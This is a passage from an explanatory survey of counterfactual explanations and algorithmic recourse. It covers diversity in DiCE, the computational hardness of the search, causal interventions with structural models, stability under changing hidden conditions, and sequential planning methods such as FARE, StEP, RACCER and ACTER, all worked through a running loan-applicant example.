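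The exact solvers find varied answers by excluding what they have already found. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* rules out each combination of features after finding it, then solves again until it has the easiest action for every combination that works. For the applicant, those combinations would be balance alone, salary alone, and perhaps both. Russell instead prohibits particular changes made by earlier answers. MACE adds a clause requiring the new answer to differ from the old ones. In one of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a model predicted that a borrower with a latest bill of $370 and a latest payment of $40 would default. One answer was to pay $1,448 and spend about the same as before. Another was to reduce the bill to zero and pay $1,241. A third was to reduce the bill to zero, pay $390 and have a graduate degree.

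DiCE searches for all k answers at once. It minimises their average prediction loss plus λ₁ times their average distance from x, minus λ₂ times a measure of diversity. To get the diversity, it builds a table K with a row and a column for each answer, where

K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

and c_i and c_j are two of the answers. An entry is 1 if the two are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The diversity is the determinant of K. For two answers this is simply 1 − K₁₂².

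The applicant's two simplest options are $5,000 more balance and $25,000 more salary. DiCE averages the MAD-weighted differences over the features, so with the MADs from the table above, the options are 1.875 apart and the determinant is 0.88. If both options were pay rises, of $25,000 and $26,000, they would be 0.025 apart and the determinant would be only 0.05. With more than two options, the determinant falls to zero if any two are identical, however different the others are. An average of the pairwise distances would penalise a duplicate much less.

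The diversity term can also produce counterfactuals that are far from the applicant's original values or that change many features. DiCE uses the distance term to keep counterfactuals close to those values. To reduce the number of changes, Ferrario and Loi explain, it then restores continuous features to their original values for as long as the prediction holds. Someone has to choose λ₁ and λ₂, which control the balance.

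### How hard the search can get

Finding the nearest counterfactual for a single decision tree is easy. A program can visit every leaf with the desired outcome, compute the smallest change to the input that reaches that leaf, and keep the smallest change overall. An ensemble is much harder because an input lands in one leaf of every tree, and a hundred trees with ten leaves each allow up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves.

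Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collect the known results on how hard counterfactuals are to compute. Finding one is easy for simple linear classifiers and single decision trees. For tree ensembles and common neural networks it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and most computer scientists think none exists. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make even the linear case hard if plausibility is tested with a neural network.

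They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for Wachter and colleagues' weighted objective can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best. This holds for tree ensembles and for neural networks with a single hidden layer, when the features are yes-or-no. The proofs build a logic puzzle into the model, so that an algorithm that met this guarantee could also solve the puzzle.

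These results concern the worst case, and the solver in MACE can often handle real forests in a minute or two. Little is known about how hard the problem is with continuous features. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be sensible to accept a reasonably good counterfactual rather than search for the best one. This seems right for most advice, since an applicant loses little if the program suggests saving $5,200 when $5,000 would do. But telling an applicant that nothing she can do will work requires a proof, so a bank that wants to be able to tell her this has a reason to choose a simpler model.

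Most current methods settle for good answers rather than optimal ones. According to Artelt and colleagues, gradient methods remain very popular for differentiable models, while evolutionary methods are common for trees and categorical features. An evolutionary search keeps a collection of candidates, runs the classifier on each, discards the worst and makes new ones by altering or combining the rest. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a black box, but it may have to run the classifier a great many times. CFNOW, a tool described in the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), first finds any change that flips the decision and then refines it. Albini and colleagues simply look up the 100 most similar past cases that had the other outcome. These are real cases, though they may differ from the original case much more than necessary.

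Older solvers are also still used as baselines. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) deals with models that read labelled examples along with each new case instead of being trained on them beforehand. It uses DiCE, with its MAD-weighted distance and determinant, for comparison.

### Answers that exploit the model

An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that people don't notice and still make an image classifier assign it to a different class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they usually make one by searching for the smallest change that flips the classification. Finding a counterfactual explanation is the same problem, and Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

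They say that attacks on images differ from counterfactual explanations in two ways. The attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a useful explanation changes a few features. The altered images also seem to lie just outside the range of real images, so they are close to the original but not possible. Karimi and colleagues add that an attacker wants a change nobody notices, while an applicant wants one she can make.

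A search meant to find useful actions can still find a flaw in the model. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* lists changes that would get a 28-year-old approved by two credit models. One change is to have been 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never. Another raises the share of available credit in use from 35.89% to 36.63%. Such changes are small and sparse, and they can reach the target prediction. But no lender would want to recommend the first, and the second seems to work only because of where the decision boundary happens to lie.

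Karimi and colleagues make a similar point about very precise searches, which may find that a few more dollars in an account would have changed the decision. They attribute this to the classifier's lack of robustness, not to the search, and suggest that such answers are more useful to the people who build the model than to applicants. Restricting the search to plausible cases, or to people like those in the data, removes some of these answers, but it would not remove the late payment, because many real borrowers have paid late once.

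## Actions and their causal effects

The search over feature changes gave the loan applicant two options, $5,000 more in the bank or $25,000 more salary. The bank would approve her with either change, but she can't simply decide to have a higher salary. She would have to get a promotion, take a second job or change employers, and any of these could affect other features. A new job might raise her income but also restart her length of employment. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use this example to show that one action can change several features at once.

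People often prefer explanations that name an action to ones that give only the counterfactual. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked 54 people to play a loan officer and rank three explanations for each of 15 decisions. About half of the first choices named a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. Another 26% named a general kind of action, such as reducing debt, and 24% gave only the counterfactual, such as an income above $42,000. Participants' choices depended partly on whether they thought the customer could carry out the action.

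The $25,000 answer also assumes that a pay rise leaves the applicant's savings unchanged. In Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's version of the example, people save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal term.

The personal term covers everything else that affects her balance, such as thrift, rent or a gift from her parents.

### The cheapest intervention

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera change what the search minimises. Instead of looking for the nearest approved profile, they look for the cheapest set of interventions that leads to one:

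minimise cost(A) subject to f(x_A) = y*.

Here A is a set of interventions, such as do(salary = $85,000), and x_A is the profile she would have after carrying them out. The cost includes only her interventions, not the changes they cause.

To find x_A, they use a standard three-step method for computing counterfactuals from a structural causal model (SCM).

1. Abduction: work out the noise terms from what actually happened. On a salary of $75,000, the equation gives a balance of $22,500 plus the personal term. She has $25,000, so her personal term is $2,500.
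2. Action: replace the equation for whatever she acts on. Her salary is now $85,000, and the equation for her balance stays as it was.
3. Prediction: compute everything else, keeping the personal term. Her balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her total under the bank's rule is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, exactly what she needs, so a $10,000 raise is enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to her total, $1 directly and $1.50 through her savings. If she had followed the original advice and raised her salary by $25,000, her total would have been $262,500, far more than necessary.

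The abduction step changes the result here. The average person with a salary of $85,000 has $25,500 in the bank and a total of $212,500, so the bank would refuse them. The applicant gets the loan because she has more savings than her salary predicts, and the calculation assumes this will still be true after the rise.

Her new profile differs from her current one by $13,000 in total, whereas a $5,000 deposit changes it by only that amount. But Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera measure cost as a share of each feature's range, and on that measure the pay rise has about half the cost of the deposit. The deposit would be cheaper in plain dollars, so someone still has to choose a sensible cost function.

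The easiest intervention never takes more effort than making the changes in a counterfactual explanation, because those changes are among the options (provided they are feasible). To estimate how much effort people might save, the same researchers used German credit data and causal equations they fitted by linear regression. One 32-year-old man asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risk. When the features were treated as independent, the easiest change was to wait six years. With the causal model, he could wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened his repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people, the recommendations that ignored causal effects took 39% more effort on average for one classifier and 65% more for another. These comparisons assume the fitted equations are correct, so they don't show whether the advice would work in practice. *From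 Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that treating features as independent can also lead to asking people to change more features than necessary.

The model also has to represent the action correctly. Setting a feature with do() cuts it off from its usual causes, which isn't always realistic. Suppose the applicant gets a $6,000 rise and borrows $2,000 from her family. She will presumably keep saving 30% of her salary, so the loan adds to those savings. Her balance reaches $28,800, and her total is again exactly $225,000. If the model fixed her balance at $27,000, it would leave out the $1,800 she saves from the rise and put her total at $216,000. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore give a second formula, for additive interventions. They also separate features that a person can act on from those that change only through their causes, such as a credit score.

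The equation leaves out time. The extra $3,000 won't be in her account on the day of the pay rise, and Beretta criticises causal recourse for ignoring how long actions take to have their effects.

### When ignoring an effect makes the advice fail

The effect of salary on savings happens to help the applicant, so the $25,000 advice would have wasted effort but still got her the loan. When a side effect works against the person, following the advice may not get them the outcome they want.

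Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that looks at income minus spending. Putting their example into dollars, suppose the lender requires a margin of $10,000 and an applicant has a margin of $5,000. If income and spending are independent, she needs to earn $5,000 more. But people who earn more usually spend more. If she spends 60 cents of each extra dollar, the rise adds only $2,000 to her margin, and the lender refuses her again. She actually needs a rise of $12,500. In general, if she spends a fraction α of any extra income, she needs

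$5,000 / (1 − α).

This grows without limit as α approaches 1, and if she spends every extra dollar, no pay rise will ever be enough.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera give the example of a rice paddy. A counterfactual explanation may recommend planting on higher ground, but temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve. The growers could build a greenhouse to keep the temperature up, and the applicant could freeze her spending, but these are further actions with their own costs.

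Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that acting on the features a counterfactual changes will, in general, produce the counterfactual's profile only if no other feature depends on them. Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026) write in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that advice that ignores causal structure can also encourage people to game the model.

### What the model has to get right

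The $10,000 answer depends on a causal graph, which shows which features affect which. In this graph, salary affects balance but not the other way round. The answer also depends on the equation, in which each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to the balance.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the noise, which is the applicant's personal term, can be worked out from her data and is independent of whatever determines her salary. If disciplined people both earn more and save more, part of the link between salary and savings comes from discipline, and a pay rise alone would add less than 30 cents per dollar to her savings.

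Beretta describes these requirements as a ladder. Data alone is enough for prediction. A causal graph lets one estimate what an action does to a group, and the equations are needed to say what it would have done to a particular person. Each step requires stronger assumptions, many of which are untestable.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true structural equations, no amount or type of data is enough to guarantee recourse in general. The exception is an action that changes only features that no other feature depends on.

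A small example from Plečko and colleagues shows why. It can be read as a training course followed by a test. Scores average 0 without the course and 1 with it, and they vary symmetrically around those averages. In one model, the course adds 1 to everyone's score. In the other, it raises the average by 1 but reverses people's positions around it, so someone who would be 0.5 above average without the course would be 0.5 below average with it. Both models predict the same distribution of scores with and without the course, so even a randomised trial couldn't tell them apart. But they differ for someone who skipped the course, scored 0.5 and needs 1 to pass. With the course, he would have scored 1.5 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

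A course that reverses everyone's position is far-fetched, and most people would readily rule it out. They would be relying on judgement, though, because no experiment could exclude it.

The $5,000 deposit avoids this difficulty. Her salary is the bank's only other input and doesn't depend on her balance, so the deposit brings her total to $225,000 whatever the savings equation is. This is a good reason to recommend the deposit even if it costs somewhat more than the pay rise.

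### Accepting some chance of failure

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues give up the guarantee and look for the cheapest action that will probably work. They propose two methods.

The first assumes that the noise is added on and follows a bell curve, but it doesn't commit to a single equation. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that considers a whole range of possible curves and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Each curve implies a different personal term for the applicant and a different balance after a pay rise, so the method produces a range of possible results. If f(x_A) is a score between 0 and 1, with approval at 0.5, the action has to satisfy

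E[f(x_A)] − γ × SD[f(x_A)] ≥ 0.5.

E is the average over the possible results and SD is their standard deviation. A larger γ requires a bigger safety margin and usually an action that takes more effort.

The second method needs only the graph. It estimates how the action would turn out for people who share every feature the action doesn't affect, without working out the applicant's personal term. A pay rise affects both of the applicant's features, so her comparison group is everyone. If personal terms average zero and are symmetric, half of all people on $90,000 would get the loan. By this estimate, she would need a $15,000 rise for an even chance, instead of $10,000, because the method ignores her above-average savings.

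The researchers tested both methods on a simulated loan problem with seven variables. They knew the true equations, so they could check whether the advice worked. These results are for a linear classifier, with cost as a percentage of each feature's range.

| How the method predicts effects | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted linear model | 19% | 15.4 |
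| Gaussian process | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The actions recommended by the linear model required almost as much change as the best possible actions, so they probably fell only slightly short in many cases. An action that aims exactly at the threshold fails if the model even slightly overestimates its effect. The linear model did much better with two other classifiers, with success rates of 80% and 94%. The Gaussian process succeeded 100% of the time with all three classifiers. In a separate test with non-additive noise, its success rate fell to 95%, compared with 100% for the method that averages over similar people.

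Both methods assume that the graph is known. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, consider cases where several graphs fit the data equally well. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes only slightly more effort and works under either graph, because it no longer matters which one affects the other.

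When many graphs are possible, there may be no action that works under all of them. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated problems with 20 features and 20 candidate graphs. When they required an action to work under every graph, 341 of 1,000 people got a recommendation, and 251 of those recommendations worked. Requiring only 80% of the graphs raised the number of recommendations to 436, but only 184 worked. The true graph could be one of the four on which the action was allowed to fail. All 436 recommendations had passed a second check against the fitted models, so passing that check is weak evidence that a recommendation will work.

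Relaxing the requirement can still help when people have few options. In a partly simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, where people couldn't add to their savings directly, the strict version found an action for only 19 of 1,000 people. Requiring an action to work in only half of the graphs raised that number to 202, and more people succeeded.

### When hidden conditions change between decisions

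So far, the calculations for an individual have kept the applicant's personal term at $2,500, just as *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) keeps every noise term fixed. This is right for asking what would have happened if she had earned more when she first applied. But her next application may be a year away, and her personal term may have changed by then, for example because she had to replace her car or pay for a wedding.

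Plečko and colleagues argue that recourse is not a counterfactual about a person who stays the same. Their main example is a student who skips office hours, fails an exam and is advised to attend them before the resit two weeks later. Her ability will be much the same at the resit, but her sleep and stress may differ, so she might pass without going to office hours.

They divide the hidden conditions into a fixed part, such as ability, and a variable part, such as sleep, which is drawn again after the person acts. The problem is then to find the cheapest action for which

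P(approved after A | current features) ≥ t,

where t is the required chance of success and the probability takes the new draw into account.

Suppose the exam score is 1 for attending office hours, plus twice the student's ability, minus stress, plus sleep. Ability, stress and sleep are unobserved, independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0, so her unobserved terms added up to 0. If they stayed the same at the resit, attending would raise her score to exactly 1 and she would certainly pass. If her ability stays the same but stress and sleep are drawn again, the sum of these terms still has mean 0 but now has variance 10/3. Her score after attending is then equally likely to be above or below 1, so her chance of passing is one half.

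Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They suggested their individual method for stable conditions, and their group method where the noise includes circumstances that may change before the next application. They also said that the two could be combined by choosing between them for each feature. Plečko and colleagues add a way to handle a single noise term that partly persists.

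#### Stability conditions

Predicting the second outcome from ordinary data requires assumptions about how the hidden conditions change. Plečko and colleagues call theirs post-recourse stability. They assume that the hidden conditions stay the same for features the action doesn't affect. For the other features, they assume that the fixed part of the hidden conditions stays the same and that the new variable part comes from the same distribution as the old one, given the fixed part.

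The exam example satisfies these conditions if students are about as tired and stressed at the resit as they were the first time, but not if they are usually more anxious and sleep worse before a resit. In one such case, if everyone attended office hours, the average resit score would be −1 instead of 1. Practice effects, where people do better on a test because they have taken it before, also violate stability.

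Under stability, a feature has the same distribution before and after the action, given the values of its causes. The bank can therefore look at existing customers who earn $85,000 to learn what balances people have at that salary. It still needs to know how well the applicant's present position predicts her future one.

#### Linking the two decisions with a copula

Plečko and colleagues represent the applicant's position as a quantile, her rank among people with the same values of the causes. If personal terms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2,500, as in Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's simulated data, her term is one standard deviation above average, so her balance is at the 84th percentile for her salary.

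A copula is a function that describes how two ranks are related, separately from the distributions they come from. Plečko and colleagues use a family called Frank's copula and set its strength with Kendall's τ, a correlation measure. She keeps her exact rank if τ is 1, and her new rank is independent of her old one if τ is 0. Their algorithm finds her current rank, draws many possible new ranks from the copula, and converts each one into a balance at her new salary. With more features, it works through the graph from causes to effects. The share of draws that the bank would approve is her estimated chance of success.

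Applying this to the applicant gives the following figures.

| τ | Chance that a $10,000 rise is enough | Rise needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | 49% | $12,100 |
| 0.5 | 38% | $15,500 |
| 0 | 16% | $21,400 |

The sharp drop between the first two rows happens because a $10,000 rise brings her to exactly $225,000, so any fall in her personal term means another refusal. The smallest change that would work if a person's circumstances stayed fixed is therefore poor advice when they vary even slightly. At τ = 0.8, though, about $2,000 of extra salary would fix most of the problem.

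τ can't be estimated from ordinary data, which include each person only once. Plečko and colleagues therefore recommend trying several values to see how much the answer changes. They did this with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. The action was to raise the share of accounts never in arrears to 85% and reduce the revolving credit balance to 20% of the limit. As expected, the predicted results spread out more as τ fell from 1 to 0.7.

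#### Learning from people who acted

If a bank records the same people before and after they act, it can estimate τ and test whether Frank's copula fits. Only people the bank refused have a reason to act, so these records are not a random sample. The method allows for this by modelling each person's new rank given their old one. The method also assumes that whether someone follows the advice depends only on features the bank can see. This may not hold if the most determined applicants are the ones who act.

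Plečko and colleagues evaluated the test on simulated before-and-after records based on the credit data. Each of the 100 runs used 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs. The test raised few false alarms when Frank's copula was correct. In another version, everyone's rank rose after they acted, which violates stability, and the test usually detected the violation.

In that case the bank can drop the copula and the stability conditions, provided it has plenty of before-and-after records. It predicts each new value directly from the old value and its old and new causes. The old value helps because it carries information about the person's hidden conditions. For linear models with bell-curve noise, Plečko and colleagues prove that with enough data, including this information multiplies the variance of the prediction error by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the old and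 new noise. In the exam example ρ is 2/3, so the variance falls by 44%.

On the simulated data where ranks always rose, this direct method came closest to the true range of results for 50 test applicants. Predicting from the new causes alone was less accurate, and the copula method was the least accurate. The tests had no second decisions for real applicants, so the right value of τ for actual borrowers remains unknown. A lender could start to estimate it from records of people who apply twice.

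## Ordered sequences of actions found by planning and search

The causal methods covered above recommend a set of actions without specifying when to take each one. But an action can have preconditions that another action must meet first. It can also take years, or make later actions easier or harder.

Belle illustrates his account of plans with a robot that can pick up an object if its hand is empty. While holding the object, the robot can drop it or quench it, which means cooling it so quickly that it becomes fragile. Fragile objects break when dropped, so a sturdy object breaks if the robot picks it up, quenches it and then drops it. If the robot drops the object before quenching it, the plan fails at the last step, because the robot can't quench something it isn't holding.

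Even when two actions can be done in either order, one order may take much more effort. De Toni, Lepri and Passerini (2023), in *Synthesizing explainable counterfactual policies for algorithmic recourse with program synthesis*, note that a better salary may be easier to get after a degree than before one. In one of their examples, a good order of actions takes 15 units of effort and a poor one takes 28. A method that doesn't model how actions affect each other would assign the same effort to every order, so it couldn't recommend one over another.

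*Order-Sensitive Sequential Interventions on Ideal Lattices* (2026) compares planning that takes order into account with simpler methods. The order-aware planning did better where order had a strong effect and about the same where the effect was weak.

### Alternative plans and their distance from the original

Belle's formal definition starts from a plan δ that leads to an outcome φ, such as "the bank refuses the loan". A counterfactual explanation is another plan δ′ that the agent can carry out, that makes φ false, and that minimizes dist(δ′, δ). The definition works with any distance. Belle suggests using the cost of the actions, but also gives measures that don't require a number for each action.

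The simplest measure of the distance between two plans, δ and δ′, is their difference in length, |length(δ′) − length(δ)|. In Belle's example, a robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it, so the object ends up whole. (Strictly, his rules would require the robot to pick it up again before repairing it.) The explanation of how the object could have ended up broken is the same plan without the repair, which is one action shorter.

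This measure compares only the number of actions. If the robot picks up the object, drops it and picks it up again, the object also ends up broken. That plan has three actions, like the original, so its distance is 0 and it counts as closer than Belle's own answer. An unrelated plan with three actions would also have a distance of 0. A better measure of closeness would count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one plan into the other.

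Belle's other basic measure compares what the two plans affect. He counts the kinds of changeable property that each plan's actions involve, such as whether the robot is holding something or whether something is broken, and takes the difference between the two counts. Suppose the robot picks up a sturdy object h and drops it, and h stays whole. These actions involve two properties, holding and being broken. To break h, the robot has to quench it before dropping it, which adds a third property, fragility, so the difference is 1.

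Suppose the robot first picks up and drops another object, d, and then picks up, quenches and drops h. This plan still involves only holding, fragility and being broken, so the difference is still 1. Minimising the set of affected properties therefore can't rule out the two irrelevant actions. In Belle's example d is glass, so dropping it breaks it. The measure doesn't count this because "broken" is already on the list and covers every object.

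Belle proposes minimising both measures together. The three-action plan is one action longer than the original and the five-action plan is three longer, which rules out the detour. He doesn't say how to choose when each measure is lowest for a different plan.

The same definition can cover what the agent knows. If the robot drops d without knowing that it is glass, d breaks but the robot doesn't know that it broke. If the plan adds a check of the material before the drop, the robot does know. Belle's paper provides definitions but no program, and he suggests adapting existing planners to do the search.

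### Recomputing the direction after each step

A planner assumes that someone will carry out the whole plan. But loan applicants often make only some of the recommended changes, which Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) call "iterative partial fulfillment" in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*. Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023) designed the StEP method for this case in *Simple Steps to Success*. StEP gives the applicant a direction in which to change her features, then computes a new direction from her updated features when she returns.

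StEP first divides past cases into clusters of similar people. For each cluster c, it computes

d_c = Σ α(‖x′ − x‖) (x′ − x),

where x is the applicant, the sum runs over the approved people x′ in the cluster, and α is a weight that shrinks with distance. The direction is a weighted sum of the arrows from her to each of them, and nearby people count for more. She gets one direction per cluster and can choose among them. Without clusters, the formula could average two very different groups of approved people and point her at a gap between them.

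Take the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, who gets the loan if her salary plus five times her balance is at least $225,000. Suppose a cluster contains two approved customers. One has a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $30,000, and the other has $95,000 and $29,000. With weights of 0.2 and 0.05, and counting in thousands of dollars, the direction is

0.2 × (5, 5) + 0.05 × (20, 4) = (2, 1.2).

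She should therefore add $2,000 to her salary for every $1,200 she adds to her savings, and she would get the loan after adding $6,250 to her salary and $3,750 to her savings. Suppose she adds only $4,000 to her salary and $1,000 to her savings, and the bank refuses her again. Her salary is now only $1,000 from the first customer's, but her savings are still $4,000 away, so the new direction will usually put more weight on saving. The process stops when the bank approves her or after a set number of rounds.

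Hamer and colleagues justify StEP's formula, which doesn't minimise the applicant's effort, with six conditions that they think any reasonable direction should meet. For example, people the bank refused should have no influence on the direction, and a small change in the data should change it only slightly. They prove that only formulas of this form meet all six. Their claim that the conditions make the choice of units irrelevant doesn't seem right, because recording balances in cents instead of dollars would make differences in balance dominate the distances, and so change the weights.

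The method takes little compute because each round makes one pass through the data, and it needs no causal model or simulator. But the proof covers only the choice of direction, so it doesn't show that the resulting path is short or that the applicant can follow it.

### Policies and programs that produce recourse

StEP always directs applicants towards people who already have loans, but a good route sometimes leads away from them at first. Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, give the example of a 25-year-old cleaner with a high school education and an income of 20,000. On the paths they show, the cleaner's income first drops to nothing, or to the 5,000 earned in a sales job, during a degree that takes three or four years. The cleaner then becomes a clerk earning 60,000 or a technician earning 80,000 and gets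 the loan.

The program FastAR finds sequences of actions by treating recourse as a Markov decision process (MDP). The states are the possible combinations of features. Each action changes one feature that the person controls, such as education, and chance can affect the result. In one example, moving up a level of education has a 50% chance of also moving the person into the next age group. Age and education can never go down.

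The objective is a reward with three parts: a penalty for every move, a further penalty for a state unlike the training data, and a large reward for reaching approval. Until then, the program earns a small reward equal to the classifier's predicted probability of approval, which indicates whether it is getting closer. In the simplest example, two features each range from 0 to 2, the classifier approves only someone with 2 for both, every move has a penalty of 1, and reaching approval earns 10. The best policy takes the shortest route to approval and stops there.

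This example has so few states that a program could solve it exactly. For real data, FastAR learns a policy by trial and error, though the policy isn't guaranteed to be the best one. After training once, it can generate recommendations for any number of people, whereas most methods start a new search for each person. *Explain the Explainer* describes ReLAX, which similarly learns to build counterfactuals step by step and then summarises what it learned as a decision tree.

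FastAR's sequences are only as realistic as the transitions it is given. Without a causal model or other constraints, the program can move from any state to any other, so its output is a list of edits to a profile, in an order that may mean nothing to the person.

Another way to get a reusable answer is to write a program that produces the sequence. In *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi use program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, to find the sequence that changes a decision and is simplest or requires the least effort. De Toni and colleagues combine program synthesis with reinforcement learning in a method called FARE.

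In FARE, the state is again the person's features. Each move is a function with an argument, such as "change income" with 500, and experts write the preconditions. The objective is

minimise Σ C(a_t, s_t) subject to a changed decision,

where C(a_t, s_t) is the cost of action a_t in state s_t. Because the cost depends on the state, getting the degree first can make the better salary cheaper.

FARE searches for sequences using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and spends most of its time on the promising branches. A neural network guides which branches the search explores first. Whenever the search finds a sequence that works, the program stores it and trains the network to reproduce it, which improves the guidance for later searches. A sequence ends when the program chooses the STOP action. If it reaches the maximum length first, it counts as a failure.

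The training reward differs slightly from the objective. A successful sequence of T actions earns λ^T, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, two actions earn 0.81 and five earn 0.59, regardless of their cost to the person. Cost matters only in a score that steers the search towards low-cost actions. FARE may therefore miss a low-cost sequence of five small actions if it finds a high-cost sequence of two big ones.

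The applicant can't learn from a trained network why she should get a degree before changing jobs, so De Toni and colleagues extract a simpler program, called E-FARE, from the network. They collect successful sequences of actions, draw a graph with a node for each kind of action, and train a small decision tree at each node to predict the next action from the person's features. The conditions in these trees serve as reasons for each step.

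FARE uses orders of magnitude fewer classifier queries than an evolutionary method for the same problem. E-FARE can produce a sequence with no queries, but the sequence is then unverified. One query at the end would show whether the classifier accepts the predicted final profile.

### Searching forward from the current state

The next two methods explain agents that act in games or simulated environments. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) starts from an agent's current state and an action the user expected instead of the one the agent chose. It searches for an easily reached state in which the agent would probably choose the expected action. The search moves between states through the agent's own actions, so the explanation includes a route to the new state.

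To compare routes, RACCER adds up three weighted scores, all of which should be low:

- the number of actions in the route,
- 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions under its own policy, and
- 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the target action when it gets there.

Gajcin and Dusparic justify the middle score with an agent that needs either a red or a blue key to open a door. If the agent prefers blue keys, telling the user that it would have gone to the door after picking up the red one misleads them about its behaviour. This score also rises with the length of the route, so long routes are penalised twice. If the agent chooses every action on the route with probability 0.9, the score is 0.19 for two actions and 0.65 for ten.

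The program searches a tree of possible futures. From each state n, it follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a)).

Q is the average value of what the search has found after the action, N(n) is the number of visits to the state, N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. The second term gives a bonus to actions that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the branch, the program tries every available action and simulates each new route 10 times to estimate its chance of success. It stops after 300 rounds, discards states where the agent doesn't choose the target action, and returns the remaining state with the best total score. With six actions available, that is about 18,000 simulated routes per explanation.

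In a small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon, RACCER answered 75% of 500 questions. It left 123 unanswered, but 80 of these asked about actions that a well-trained agent would never take. For the other 43, or 8.6% of the total, an answer existed and the search missed it. In another game, where the agent crosses a frozen lake, the search missed answers to 5 of 400 questions. GANterfactual-RL, an image-based method, always returned an answer, but the agent would have chosen the target action in only 58% and 46% of its answers. This comparison is a little unfair because GANterfactual-RL was built for visual tasks. People who saw RACCER's explanations also predicted the agent's actions somewhat better.

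### Searching back from a failure

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) looks for earlier actions that would have prevented a failure, such as a car crash. Gajcin and Dusparic object to explanations that change only the final state. For example, saying that a car would have avoided a crash in the left lane is no use if another vehicle was blocking that lane. ACTER goes back k steps, to a state the car was in, and searches for a different sequence of actions from there.

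A sequence is valid if it avoids the failure when the program replays the same random events, such as the same weather or the same behaviour by other drivers. ACTER treats validity as a constraint and has four objectives:

1. make the changes to the actions small;
2. change few actions;
3. avoid the failure under other random events too; and
4. change recent actions rather than early ones.

In the highway task, the first two objectives are the same because the car can only speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. There are no actions in between these options, so the size of the change is the share of actions that differ.

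The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, starting with slightly altered copies of the failed sequence. It gives priority to a sequence if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When too many sequences qualify, it keeps those whose scores differ most. The user gets several options and can choose between, say, changing one action and changing two for a better chance of safety. The search stops after a fixed number of generations, 5 for the highway task and 10 for a farming task.

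Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes and on 62 cases where an agent let a tomato plant die. ACTER found a way to prevent 89% of the crashes, compared with 53% for the best alternative, which picked one important action and tried random replacements for it. On average, ACTER changed 1.5 of the last five actions, and its sequences prevented the crash in 85% of simulations with different traffic.

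For every dead plant, ACTER found actions that would have saved it, often just harvesting sooner. However, the reported chance of these actions working in other weather is 0.0, both for ACTER and for every other method that found an answer. Taken at face value, this means the actions would have saved the plant only in the weather it actually had, so they explain the past failure, but a farmer shouldn't rely on them next season.

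### Actions that can take any value

Insulin doses differ from lane changes because there are endlessly many of them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* deals with this case. It takes a recorded run, such as an hour of insulin doses at three-minute intervals, and looks for doses that would have given a higher total reward while staying close to the original ones. The distance between the recorded doses a and the new doses a′ is

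D = Σ |a_i − a′_i| / (|a_i| + δ),

where δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.05 to 0.06 units adds about 0.2 to the distance. If the original dose was zero, even a tiny injection can count as a huge change, depending on δ.

In the paper's example, the reward is highest when the patient's blood glucose is in a healthy range, and the recorded hour scores 12.8. An alternative at a distance of 1.13 scores 13.7 and gives 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL, a rule that a doctor might set.

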